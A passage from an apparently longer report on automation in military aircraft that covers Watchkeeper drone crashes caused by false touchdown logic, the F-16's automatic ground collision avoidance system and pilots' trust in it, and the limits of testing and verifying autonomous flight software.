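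Crews would probably have to retrain under either policy, but only because of general duties. An American commander has to use the jet consistently with its operators' training, and sending up pilots who expected the old turn would arguably breach that duty. But the directive requires only a periodic review of training, and the update might arrive between reviews. Neither document expressly requires crews to finish retraining before they fly with new software, which seems the most serious gap in both. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a more capable aircraft can make the team worse if its operator becomes less able to recognise its limits.

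If the same jet carried no weapons, Directive 3000.09 would not apply, though other American rules on airworthiness and training could. An unexpected turn would endanger the fighter pilot just as much. In Britain, JSP 936 would still apply in full, and the Military Aviation Authority's articles on design changes and aircrew training could add duties.

Since 8 September 2026, the department's newer software rules have required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules would not close the gap, because a reviewer might find the new code sound without knowing what the pilot expects the jet to do.

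### Measuring whether a system is understandable

The directive sets no measurable threshold for "readily understandable," so a manufacturer and a test pilot could disagree about whether the same display qualifies. The requirement is also partly circular because it refers to trained operators. If operators fail to understand an interface, the service can train them for longer and then declare that it meets the requirement.

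The U.S. Department of Defense has made the phrase a little more definite. The 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09* gave no example of it. The 2023 version gives one, an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Testers can check this by asking pilots whether they or the system is responsible for each action at various points in a mission. But a pilot could answer every question correctly and still not know when the jet's evasive manoeuvre was likely to fail.

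The directive also requires other officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI principles, one of which is that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology. It separately calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy, but no minimum for an operator's ability to predict what the system will do.

JSP 936 takes a better approach, requiring projects to turn users' needs into human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria. Each project therefore has to write down what would count as success, and can set different criteria for different operators. However, a project can also set criteria that are too easy to meet. The ministry also concedes that its existing human-factors policy and standard, which military projects must apply, do not specifically address AI.

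Only some of the more detailed guidance is public. *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, describes Part 2 of JSP 936 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important guide to how the ministry expects suppliers to assure AI in practice.

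A project could set a numerical threshold for how well pilots must predict the invented jet's behavior. Testers might show pilots a series of encounters, stop each one when the jet detects a radar, and ask where the jet will turn. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the update changes the turn in one encounter out of ten. A pilot who knew the old software perfectly but had never heard of the update would get every changed encounter wrong and still pass with 90%.

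A better test would score the changed cases separately. A pilot with a true success rate of 90% in those cases would have about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of predicting 29 independent cases in a row correctly, so a perfect score on 29 cases would be good evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that the pilot's true rate was above 90%. Running 29 simulations is manageable for one kind of manoeuvre, but the number grows quickly if the update changes many behaviours. The test also covers only the changes that engineers know they have made.

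## Accidents in which crews did not know what the automation would do

Accident investigators sometimes discover software behaviour that engineers had not known to test, as they did after crashes of Watchkeeper, the British Army's uncrewed surveillance aircraft, which takes off and lands automatically. At least five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. In three of those crashes, the software incorrectly determined whether the aircraft was on the ground.

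### How the software detects a landing

Watchkeeper has a wingspan of about 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kg. Its crew sit in a purpose-built container on the ground and send commands to an onboard computer, which flies the aircraft from engine start to engine shutdown. They have no direct control of the wing and tail surfaces. The UK Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, but its landing is automated rather than autonomous because the designers specified every step in advance.

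The landing begins at the Connect Point, the last waypoint on the route home. The aircraft lowers its flaps, switches on two laser altimeters and descends at 3 degrees, then halves that angle seven metres above the runway. When the software registers a touchdown, it commands the tail surfaces to push the nose down so that the nose wheel grips the runway and can steer, but if the aircraft is still in the air, this command puts it into a dive.

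Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, detected the ground with a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Some of these switches failed, and Watchkeeper had to use rough strips that were more likely to damage them. Thales UK, the main contractor, therefore chose to infer the touchdown in software. (Watchkeeper does have a switch on its nose leg, which keeps the radar and laser off on the ground, but the landing software ignores it.) The software registers a touchdown when three conditions hold:

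- The aircraft has passed the Connect Point and is in a landing mode.
- A laser altimeter reading below 1 metre has opened a "ground touch window", a short period in which the software looks for a touchdown.
- A measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, exceeds the pitch rate, in degrees per second, by more than 7 for a tenth of a second.

The third condition reflects a normal landing, in which the runway pushes the main wheels up and the nose drops. But the condition can also be met without an upward push if the nose drops fast enough. For example, with a pitch rate of −12 and an acceleration measure of −4, the difference is 8, and the software registers a touchdown.

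Several automatic checks can abandon the landing and send the aircraft round again. One does so if the aircraft has not begun its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of the window opening. Crews can override many of these checks one at a time. They can also select Master Override, which suppresses all of them and leaves only the crew's own abort button. Thales recommended using it when another circuit might put lives at greater risk.

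### The loss of WK031 in 2014

On 16 October 2014, Watchkeeper WK031 was approaching West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, in worsening weather. Its civilian crew worked for UAV Tactical Systems, the joint venture that manufactured Watchkeeper, and UAS Vision reported that they included two experienced former RAF pilots. The crew overrode part of the automatic landing system because they feared the aircraft would fly into a thunderstorm.

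The aircraft pitched sharply nose down at a height of 3 to 4.5 metres and hit the ground. The ministry published its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) almost two years later. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the findings, *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, the crew's precautions against the weather had caused the system to register that the aircraft was already on the ground.

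The later inquiry by the Defence Safety Authority explains how a precaution could do this. Master Override normally does not change the ground touch window. But if the software has also rejected the laser altimeters, the window opens at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in the GPS height. WK031 crashed after a false touchdown in a window that had opened at 20 metres, which implies that its crew had selected Master Override.

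The difference in height matters because it leaves far more time for a software error. At the usual approach speed of 55 knots in still air, the aircraft descends the last metre in little more than a second, but it takes about 17 seconds to descend from 20 metres to 1. Throughout that time, a sudden movement of the nose could register as a touchdown, and Master Override would suppress the 2.8-second check that might otherwise have caught the error.

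Master Override therefore stopped the aircraft from abandoning the landing, as the crew wanted, but it also changed how the software recognised the ground. Nothing in its name suggested this second effect. Endsley's advice to keep modes few and conspicuous would not have been enough, because a crew could know that Master Override was on without knowing that it had this effect.

The Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying Watchkeeper on 18 March. Eight days later, Thales gave a presentation on the use of Master Override at a meeting about the accident. In June, the company produced a note on possible modifications. The aircraft that crashed in November could still register that it had landed while it was still flying.

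### The loss of WK006 in 2015

WK006 took off on a training flight from Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015, with visibility at 150 metres. The captain was an instructor with 92 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper. The pilot had 48 hours and had finished the conversion course less than three weeks earlier. When they brought the aircraft back in the afternoon, the cloud base was still below 100 feet. The ground radar that normally guides the landing had also failed, so the aircraft would land by GPS.

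The crew followed a published procedure for landing in low cloud. Laser altimeters can register cloud as the ground, which sets off false warnings that the aircraft is too low. The procedure in the flight reference cards was to suppress these warnings with an override called Altitude Deviation. The names of this override and another, Ground Proximity, were swapped, which the inquiry describes as a known problem.

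On the first approach, the altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 metres as the aircraft passed the Connect Point, when it was actually more than 300 feet up. The ground touch window opened, the software detected no touchdown, and after 2.8 seconds it abandoned the landing. The crew saw the caution "Land Status Timeout" and sent the landing command again to make sure the aircraft had received it, which suggests they thought the caution meant the first command had not got through. The aircraft then turned towards the start of the landing route, which the crew had not intended, and they aborted manually.

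The second approach came closer to an accident. The altimeters again read less than a metre, and this time the software registered a touchdown followed by a bounce. The crew's display briefly showed "Air Jump", the term for a bounce. The same check then triggered an abort, and the same caution appeared. The crew discussed the problem with the authorising officer, who had approved the flight, and selected Master Override so that the aircraft could not abandon a third attempt.

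| Time | Height | What the software registered | What happened |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 110 m | Altimeter readings of 0.34 m and 0.94 m | The ground touch window opened |
| 15:49:47.2 | About 110 m | A touchdown, then a bounce | "Air Jump" appeared briefly on the display |
| 15:49:48.8 | About 100 m | No landing roll within 2.8 seconds | Master Override suppressed the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 99 m | Aircraft on the ground | The aircraft continued its normal descent |
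| 15:50:25.5 | 41 m | Altimeter readings that could not be right | Master Override suppressed another abort |
| 15:50:46.3 | 7 m | Height for reducing the descent, then ground contact | The tail surfaces pushed the nose down |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 m | Sudden change in acceleration and pitch | The aircraft hit the ground at 35 degrees nose down |

An ordinary manoeuvre caused the false touchdown. The aircraft reached the Connect Point slightly above its glide path and pitched down to join it, fast enough to meet the third condition. The Defence Safety Authority panel noted that operators might avoid this by placing the waypoints so that the aircraft arrived at the right height.

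For 57 seconds the software treated the aircraft as being on the ground while it flew a normal approach. A crew who understood the landing logic could have aborted the approach in that time. An "Air Jump" message at 100 metres could only mean that the software had already registered a touchdown. The abort button still worked under Master Override, and any abort would have reset the software to "in air". But the crew needed to connect a message that lasted about two seconds with a command that the aircraft would carry out almost a minute later.

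### What the inquiry blamed

The panel distinguished causal factors, which led directly to the accident, from contributory factors, which made it more likely. It named three causal factors, none of which was an action by the crew: the cloud at the Connect Point, the software's use of laser altimeter readings there, and flawed logic in the flight computer.

The altimeters were working properly. Watchkeeper's technical manual gave their effective range as 1 to 30 metres and their manufacturer gave it as 1 to 50, but the software began to use their readings at about 110 metres, where any reading was more likely to come from cloud than from the ground. The designers had also omitted a comparison with the GPS or barometric height, either of which would have exposed the error at once.

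Yet the software did what its specification required. The panel checked the specification clause by clause and found that the recorded data met the conditions for each wrong step the software took. Verification could therefore have passed the software, but validation should have caught the problem, because the specification was wrong for an aircraft that Thales and the Army both described as "all-weather". Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reports that, after the inquiry, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said people should stop thinking of it as an all-weather aircraft.

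Many of the contributory factors concerned documents. The aircraft's documents set no formal limits on cloud or visibility for landing, so when the crew checked the rules, they found nothing against landing. The reference cards and the technical manual gave different low-cloud procedures, and the documents were also inconsistent about when to apply overrides. The panel thought that crews had become so used to the low-cloud procedure that they considered landing in cloud safe. Watchkeeper's documents had also caused problems during its development, when safety-critical deficiencies in the technical publications and errors in the training material helped delay its entry into service.

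The Defence Safety Authority (2016) also found that the people around the crew were poorly placed to help. The authorising officer, a civilian contractor, had 435 hours on Watchkeeper but no specific training in authorising its flights. He did not put on a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and did not hear of the problem until the aircraft crashed. Nobody asked the manufacturer for advice, although crews of the RAF's Reaper drones routinely seek such advice.

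The panel called the choice of Master Override premature. The crew had time to think. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. The captain felt pressure to land before the crew's duty period ended, but about three hours of it remained.

Waiting might not have solved the problem, though. An hour after the crash, the cloud base had risen only to about 200 feet, still well below the Connect Point. By then it was nearly dark, and the ground team had not kept up its night-flying practice. The extra time would have been most useful for calling someone who could explain "Air Jump".

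### Two losses in 2017 and one in 2018

Two more Watchkeepers fell into the sea off Wales in early 2017. The first crashed on 3 February during a bad-weather trial of a new ice detection system. Investigators concluded that moisture in an airspeed sensor had caused the automatic flight system to malfunction and the aircraft to stall, according to Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea*. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers the second crash, on 24 March. A computer failure caused that crash and inadequate training contributed, according to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*.

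Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, harshly criticised both Thales and the ministry over these two losses. Janes quoted him as saying they were "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and had given its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". If the manufacturer and the owner did not understand the aircraft, better crew training could have helped only to a limited extent.

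On 13 June 2018, a date given in a request to the Ministry of Defence (2019), WK050 touched down at West Wales Airport beyond its intended point, and the landing software failed to register that it had landed. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the system abandoned the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres past the intended landing point.

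Investigators quoted by Forces News found that the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have made another approach. The article says this would have happened if the crew had "taken control", but it must mean if they had not, because the pilot's intervention ended the climb. Cutting the engine is a reasonable way to stop an aircraft that is about to run off a runway, but it was the wrong response for one already 12 metres up and climbing under automatic control.

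If designers require stronger evidence before the software registers a touchdown, it will register fewer false ones but may miss more real ones. A second, independent source of evidence can reduce both errors. In the 2015 accident, checking against GPS height would have ruled out a touchdown at 100 metres without making a real one harder to detect.

### Three kinds of failure

These accidents all began with a fault in the aircraft, its software or its sensors. Such a fault does not always make an accident inevitable, so the crews' understanding could still have made a difference. A useful question is what knowledge could have saved the aircraft and who had it.

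Sometimes the crew lack knowledge that someone they could contact has, and training, better documents or a telephone call can provide it. In other cases, nobody they could consult has the knowledge, and engineers have to discover it before anyone can teach it. Some faults require a design change because no crew could correct them, however well informed.

| Loss | Knowledge that might have saved the aircraft | Kind of failure |
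|---|---|---|
| WK031, 2014 | Master Override can raise the ground touch window to 20 metres | Missing knowledge, since the specification contained it |
| WK006, 2015 | "Air Jump" at 100 metres means that the aircraft will dive near the runway | Between missing knowledge and knowledge out of reach |
| Airspeed sensor loss, February 2017 | Possibly none once the sensor had failed | Probably a fault the crew could not correct |
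| WK043, March 2017 | Uncertain, though better training might have helped | Mixed: a computer failure made worse by poor training |
| WK050, 2018 | The automatic climb is safe to leave alone | Missing knowledge after a software fault |

WK006 is the hardest accident to classify. The low-cloud procedure prescribed an override mainly to suppress warnings caused by false low readings in cloud at the Connect Point, so the false readings were already known. The software specification stated that a low reading opened the ground touch window. Anyone who put these two facts together would have seen the danger, and the loss of WK031 had already shown what a false touchdown could do.

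However, the facts were in different documents, and Elbit, the Israeli company responsible for the air vehicle, owned the specification. Even the accident panel could read the specification only while supervised by Thales and UAV Tactical Systems. An engineer on the telephone might have connected the facts in time. But given Felton's later criticism, the engineer might instead have confirmed that Master Override was the right choice.

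How an accident is sorted also depends on the moment chosen. Once the first 2017 aircraft had lost a reliable airspeed reading, the crew may have had no way to recover it. Before take-off, someone could still have decided that the aircraft should not fly in those conditions, but only if they knew how moisture affected the sensor. Many other faults that no crew could correct in flight also involve something that someone on the ground did not know.

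### The flights that never reach an investigator

*Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, a guidance document from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes 50 cases in which airline pilots failed to return an aircraft to its intended path in time. In almost all of them, the crew either did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct it. It is difficult to say from such cases how dangerous a lack of understanding is in general, because investigators study flights that ended badly.

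All 50 crews had failed to recover, so these incidents alone cannot show whether misunderstanding the automation raised the risk. That depends on how often crews with the same gaps in their knowledge flew without trouble. If 95% of crews in such incidents misunderstood the automation and 95% of all other crews did too, the misunderstanding would not have raised the risk. If only half of the other crews misunderstood it, the odds of an incident would be 19 times as high for crews who misunderstood the automation as for crews who understood it.

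On WK006's first two approaches, the altimeters made the same error as on the third and the crew understood the software no better, but the automatic checks made the aircraft go around. Approaches like these usually go unrecorded, and no panel would have examined them if the third had succeeded. The low-cloud procedure had become normal, which suggests that other crews had used it and landed safely. Crews would have gained confidence in the procedure from those flights without learning how close the software had come to registering a touchdown in the air.

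Watchkeeper's computer recorded the altimeter readings, the timeouts and every change between "in air" and "on ground". According to Janes, Felton's criticisms included a failure to make the most of simulation and data. An analyst could search the records of uneventful flights for ground touch windows that opened too high, and count how many led to a false touchdown. This would measure how often the software went wrong. To learn how often crews misunderstood it, someone would also have to ask them, soon after an uneventful landing, what they thought the messages had meant.

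The Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some technical details from its published report on WK050 because it said releasing them would harm a contractor's commercial interests. It also redacted material that might have damaged relations with allies. Operators of similar aircraft may therefore learn that the software failed to register a landing, but not enough about the cause to check their own aircraft.

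## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes the controls for a few seconds only if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot flies the rest of the time, whereas Watchkeeper's crews relied on software to fly every landing. The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014.

The system guards against crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because of disorientation, fixation on a target or loss of consciousness under high g-forces. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Training and cockpit warnings had not solved the problem. Suplisson's 2015 doctoral thesis on extending the system to larger aircraft cites a 2006 Pentagon finding that the rate of these crashes among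 US fighters had not changed significantly in 40 years. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

### From map to manoeuvre

The software takes the aircraft's position from a unit that combines GPS with inertial sensors, and compares it with a stored map of the ground. The map comes from a 2000 Space Shuttle radar survey and records the ground's height about every 90 metres. Engineers chose a stored map partly because a radar that constantly scanned the terrain could reveal the fighter to an enemy.

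The software searches a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a side-on profile, using the highest point at each distance. Twelve times a second, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The pilot notices nothing until this path no longer clears the profile by a safety margin, at which point the software takes the controls.

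The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a pull, normally at 5g. If the aircraft is banked at 90 degrees or less, it rolls and pulls at the same time. If it is banked at more than 90 degrees, it rolls first, because pulling while inverted would steer it towards the ground. At low speeds, when the wings cannot produce 5g, the system can recover the aircraft with as little as 2g. A loud tone sounds, and two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display meet to form an X.

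Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can also override the system. Separate software on the F-16 gives earlier warnings to pull up and is designed for an alert pilot. Sweden's Gripen fighter has a similar automatic recovery system, but that system also gives the warning itself, about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it acts.

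Lockheed Martin developed the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2016 a student pilot with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the whole episode lasted just under 30 seconds, according to the pilot-written site Fighter Sweep. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* recounts that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

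### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because a recovery that starts from a wrong position could fly a safe aircraft into a hill, and a system that pilots have turned off cannot protect them. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots turn off automatic systems that constantly interfere, and that unwanted recoveries could distract or disorient them.

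To satisfy the first rule, the software moves the aircraft only when it has reliable data. If the navigation data degrades beyond set tolerances, a monitor puts the system in standby. Watchkeeper's landing software had no comparable check on its laser altimeters.

The second rule means the system must wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find that moment, American and Swedish researchers ran flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California from January to October 1997. Test pilots flew towards the ground and pressed a switch that started the same roll and pull. They repeated each run at lower heights for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after every recovery. The researchers measured each recovery by its "time available", the seconds left before the manoeuvre would start too late to clear the ground. They put the boundary between a nuisance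 and an acceptable rescue at 1.5 seconds.

A rough calculation shows how little room this leaves. The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is approximately

*h* ≈ *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*),

where *V* is its speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *n* the pull in g (here 5) and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 450 knots, or 232 metres per second, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive with its wings already level loses about 183 metres. It is also descending at 116 metres per second, so it falls 174 metres in 1.5 seconds. A recovery that began above about 357 metres would annoy the pilot, and one that began below 183 metres would fail. The software has 18 calculations in which to act between those heights. (The real system needs more height, because it has to allow for the roll, the time the pull takes to build up and a safety margin.)

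In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the corresponding heights are about 81 and 21 metres. No fixed minimum height would work for both dives, because a floor at 357 metres would interrupt ordinary low flying and one at 81 metres would come too late for the steeper dive. The F-22 fighter does use a fixed floor, called a "line in the sky", which the pilot sets as an altitude above sea level. This system is simpler, but it takes no account of the terrain below.

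The 1.5-second boundary rests on the judgement of a few test pilots in one type of aircraft. Suplisson writes that engineers would have to repeat the tests to find the boundary for a transport or a bomber.

### Where the protection is weaker

The second rule sometimes reduces protection. In early tests, pilots flying through a canyon could not get as low as they wanted because the software treated points on the canyon walls as ground ahead. Engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and automatically narrows the area of the map that the software searches. Pilots then got fewer unwanted recoveries but less protection from a collision. A pilot who did not know about the change could expect more help in a canyon than the system would give. This is similar to the hidden effect of Watchkeeper's Master Override, but milder.

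The developers count a crash as preventable only if the aircraft was working and had its landing gear up. The system also escapes only by climbing and does not plan a route around a mountain. This works for a fighter with plenty of power but would work less well for a heavily loaded transport.

The system also depends on other equipment. Taiwan lost an F-16 at sea on 6 January 2026, before its air force had installed the system. A former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the accident on the lack of the system, and pointed out that it would not have worked if the mission computer had failed. Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight controls, which must be partly converted to digital before the system can be installed. Taiwan's defence minister expected installation to begin at the end of 2026 and finish a year later, if the tests went well.

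### The record so far

The system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to the highest official count. Hobbs and Li, who worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, gave that figure in 2023, and Lockheed Martin gives the same one. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the page is older. There seems to be no newer public total, although Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

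The count is plausible given earlier losses. According to Suplisson, 17 F-16s and 14 of their pilots were lost from 2000 to 2013 in crashes the system could have prevented, or about 1.2 aircraft a year. Twelve saves between late 2014 and 2023 come to about 1.3 a year. The comparison is crude because it ignores changes in the fleet and in flying hours, as well as any crashes the system failed to prevent. No one can prove that a particular pilot would have crashed, but false saves are less likely because the system triggers so late that an alert pilot would normally have acted already.

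Before the system entered service, the developers flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 fails. That is a good result for a last resort, though far short of what civil regulators demand of critical avionics. The tests also provide little evidence of how often the system activates unnecessarily, because they measured whether recoveries work when needed.

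The developers also sorted past F-16 crashes of this type into nine categories and flew 48 tests across them. From the reconstructed crashes, they estimated that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of the accidents. The estimate assumes that the system is switched on and has good data.

The long delay before the system entered service was also costly. By the end of 1998 the joint American and Swedish programme had what Suplisson calls the "80% solution" for fighters, but there was no money for more flight tests. The Pentagon funded further work in 2007, after a campaign to reduce accidents. Mapes, whose research helped persuade the Air Force to adopt the system, estimated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*.

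### What pilots told researchers

The Air Force Research Laboratory began studying pilots' trust in the system before it reached ordinary squadrons. Nhut Tan Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led a case study from 2012 to 2014 with colleagues including Kolina Koltai. They asked test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots how trust had developed and how culture and organisation affected it.

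The laboratory began a four-year field study that started from Ho's questions. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) described the study as it was getting under way. The researchers, including Joseph Lyons, planned to visit F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out a large survey in April 2015. They wanted to follow operational pilots as they gained experience and find out what undermined calibrated trust.

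Pilots trusted the system more when it performed reliably and did not interfere with flying or fighting. They also trusted it more when they could tell what it was doing, saw a convincing reason for having it and were familiar with its behaviour. Hobbs and Li note that operators form a better impression of a system when it behaves as their instructors said it would. Accounts and videos of real saves also raised trust.

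Unwanted activations lowered pilots' trust, and designers were cautious in large part because they feared pilots would switch the system off. However, interviews record pilots' own explanations and cannot show how much each factor contributed. A favourable opinion also does not establish that trust is calibrated, since a pilot could admire the system for preventing crashes and still be wrong about what it does in a canyon.

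### Why this system was easy to trust

Auto GCAS is designed only to prevent collisions with the ground. The FAA VAIL Project recommends that each safety system deal with a single type of threat so that it stays simple, and this simplicity helps F-16 pilots as much as engineers. Pilots can learn one manoeuvre and one rule, which is that the system acts only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They can use the rule to predict when the system will act, but not to identify every condition in which it will fail to act, such as when it is in standby or has narrowed its search in a canyon.

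Its successes are also unusually easy to see, because the head-up display records the dive, the chevrons and the recovery, and the pilot survives to describe them. Air Force Reserve Command reported that the student saved in 2016 later visited Edwards to meet the people who had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who had died in 2001 in the kind of crash the system prevents. Watchkeeper crews had no such feedback from their near misses.

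The override probably matters more for pilot acceptance than for safety. A pilot has little time to use it in the last second and a half, and an unconscious pilot cannot use it at all. But it lets a pilot who is deliberately flying close to the ground keep control of the aircraft.

The system also has the advantage of not needing the pilot to supervise it. The pilot flies the aircraft and the software is the backup, so the pilot stays practised and involved, which largely avoids the automation conundrum. The pilot has to know enough about the system to leave it on, but does not have to diagnose it in flight. Pilots could still over-trust it by taking more risks near the ground. The US Navy warns its crews that their ground-warning systems are backups, not aids to performance. However, an F-16 recovery comes so late and so violently that few pilots are likely to plan on using it.

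### Other aircraft and tactical decisions

In interviews at operational bases, the field researchers also asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about two systems the pilots had not used. One was an automatic air collision avoidance system, already flown in tests, which predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and takes control to prevent a mid-air collision. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and take orders from the pilot leading the formation. The researchers gave the pilots written descriptions and asked for the biggest barrier to trusting each system.

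Pilots' answers about air collision avoidance mostly concerned performance. Pilots worried that the system would interfere when they had to fly close to another aircraft, for example in practice dogfights or to check a colleague's jet for damage. In close formation, avoiding one aircraft might steer them into another. Some F-22 pilots feared that the system would put them at a disadvantage if it activated in combat. They also doubted the data links, since the system has to deal with aircraft that do not carry it.

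These doubts arise because another aircraft, unlike terrain, can turn at any moment. Dogfighting pilots also fly close to each other on purpose, so there may be very little margin between a normal pass and a real emergency. Pilots nevertheless saw value in a last-ditch manoeuvre if it was highly reliable and rarely interfered. The approach used in 1997, with pilots flying closer and closer passes, could help to find the boundary between normal passes and emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory has since combined the air and ground systems, and in 2020 its *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* described the result as close to entering service.

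Pilots had broader concerns about the wingman. They worried most that directing it would add to their already high workload. They also questioned its reliability, its ability to adapt and the absence of a human decision maker in the cockpit. Some mentioned that it might be hacked or fly into them. Pilots also saw benefits, such as sending it against dangerous targets or having it jam missile batteries. They were reacting to a short description of an immature idea, so some of their concerns may reflect uncertainty more than a settled view.

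Still, the contrast suggests that pilots' trust in Auto GCAS will not extend far into tactics. Designers can test whether a predicted path clears the ground, but they have no equally clear test for whether an aircraft has chosen the right target or the right side of a valley. They also cannot tell the software to wait until an alert pilot would have acted when good pilots would disagree about what to do. Successes are harder to recognise too, because if an autonomous wingman takes an unexpected route and survives, the pilot may never learn whether the route protected it or the enemy was not watching.

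The researchers recommended explaining a future system's goals and priorities to pilots, training them with it in situations that stretch its abilities, and showing them videos of its failures as well as its successes. After some of the interviews, an expert showed pilots a test video in which the air collision system worked during a close, high-speed pass, and their trust rose almost immediately. Pilots can learn very little from one success about where a system fails, and the researchers warned that videos could make inexperienced pilots trust a system too much.

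Verification is another obstacle. The US Navy considered making its own ground-warning system automatic on the F/A-18 Super Hornet, but the programme office could not justify the time and money needed to check software that would take control from a pilot. The Navy had not lost a Super Hornet in the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent since 2004. Software that chooses tactics will be harder to check than this system, which has one narrow job.

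Engineers may not have to verify every part of an autonomous system to the same standard if a separate system can correct dangerous failures. In 1995 an experimental F-16 was testing an automated bombing system when an undetected failure sent it into a 5g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. An early version of Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet and levelled the aircraft at 290, without needing any information about bombing. The pilot reacted half a second later than the software. Analysts calculated that with this delay the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet, putting it 185 feet below the ground.

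## Safety monitors around software that cannot be fully verified

Monitors like the one that saved the experimental F-16 appeal to designers of autonomous aircraft because testing alone cannot show that complex software is safe, and mathematical proof is seldom possible.

### How long a flight test would take

Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per flight hour. The probability of flying *T* hours without one is exp(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, testers must fly without a failure for so long that an aircraft with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

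*T* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours.

A hundred aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate the required three million hours. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Demonstrating that a system meets the civil standard for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, would require three billion hours.

Makers of ordinary avionics rely on design analysis, duplicate parts and component tests. These methods work best when engineers can specify what each part should do. Simulators can cheaply supply millions of hours of testing, but only for situations that someone has modelled correctly.

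The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble real missions. This assumption is hard to meet for autonomous systems because they have to work in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*). *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) adds that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the assumed surroundings and threats. A new enemy jammer, for example, could suddenly make years of flight records less relevant.

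A software change can also void the evidence. Engineers normally qualify a design once for all copies, but the qualification holds only while the design stays the same. If developers retrained a neural network every three months, the hundred aircraft would fly 7,500 hours between updates. Even with no failures, those hours would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 2,500 hours. Engineers could argue that some of the older evidence still applied, but they would have to show which behaviour the update had left unchanged, and retraining can alter every number in a network.

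### What mathematics can prove about a neural network

Formal verification checks every input in a region at once, whereas a test checks one input at a time. The engineer states a property, such as that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

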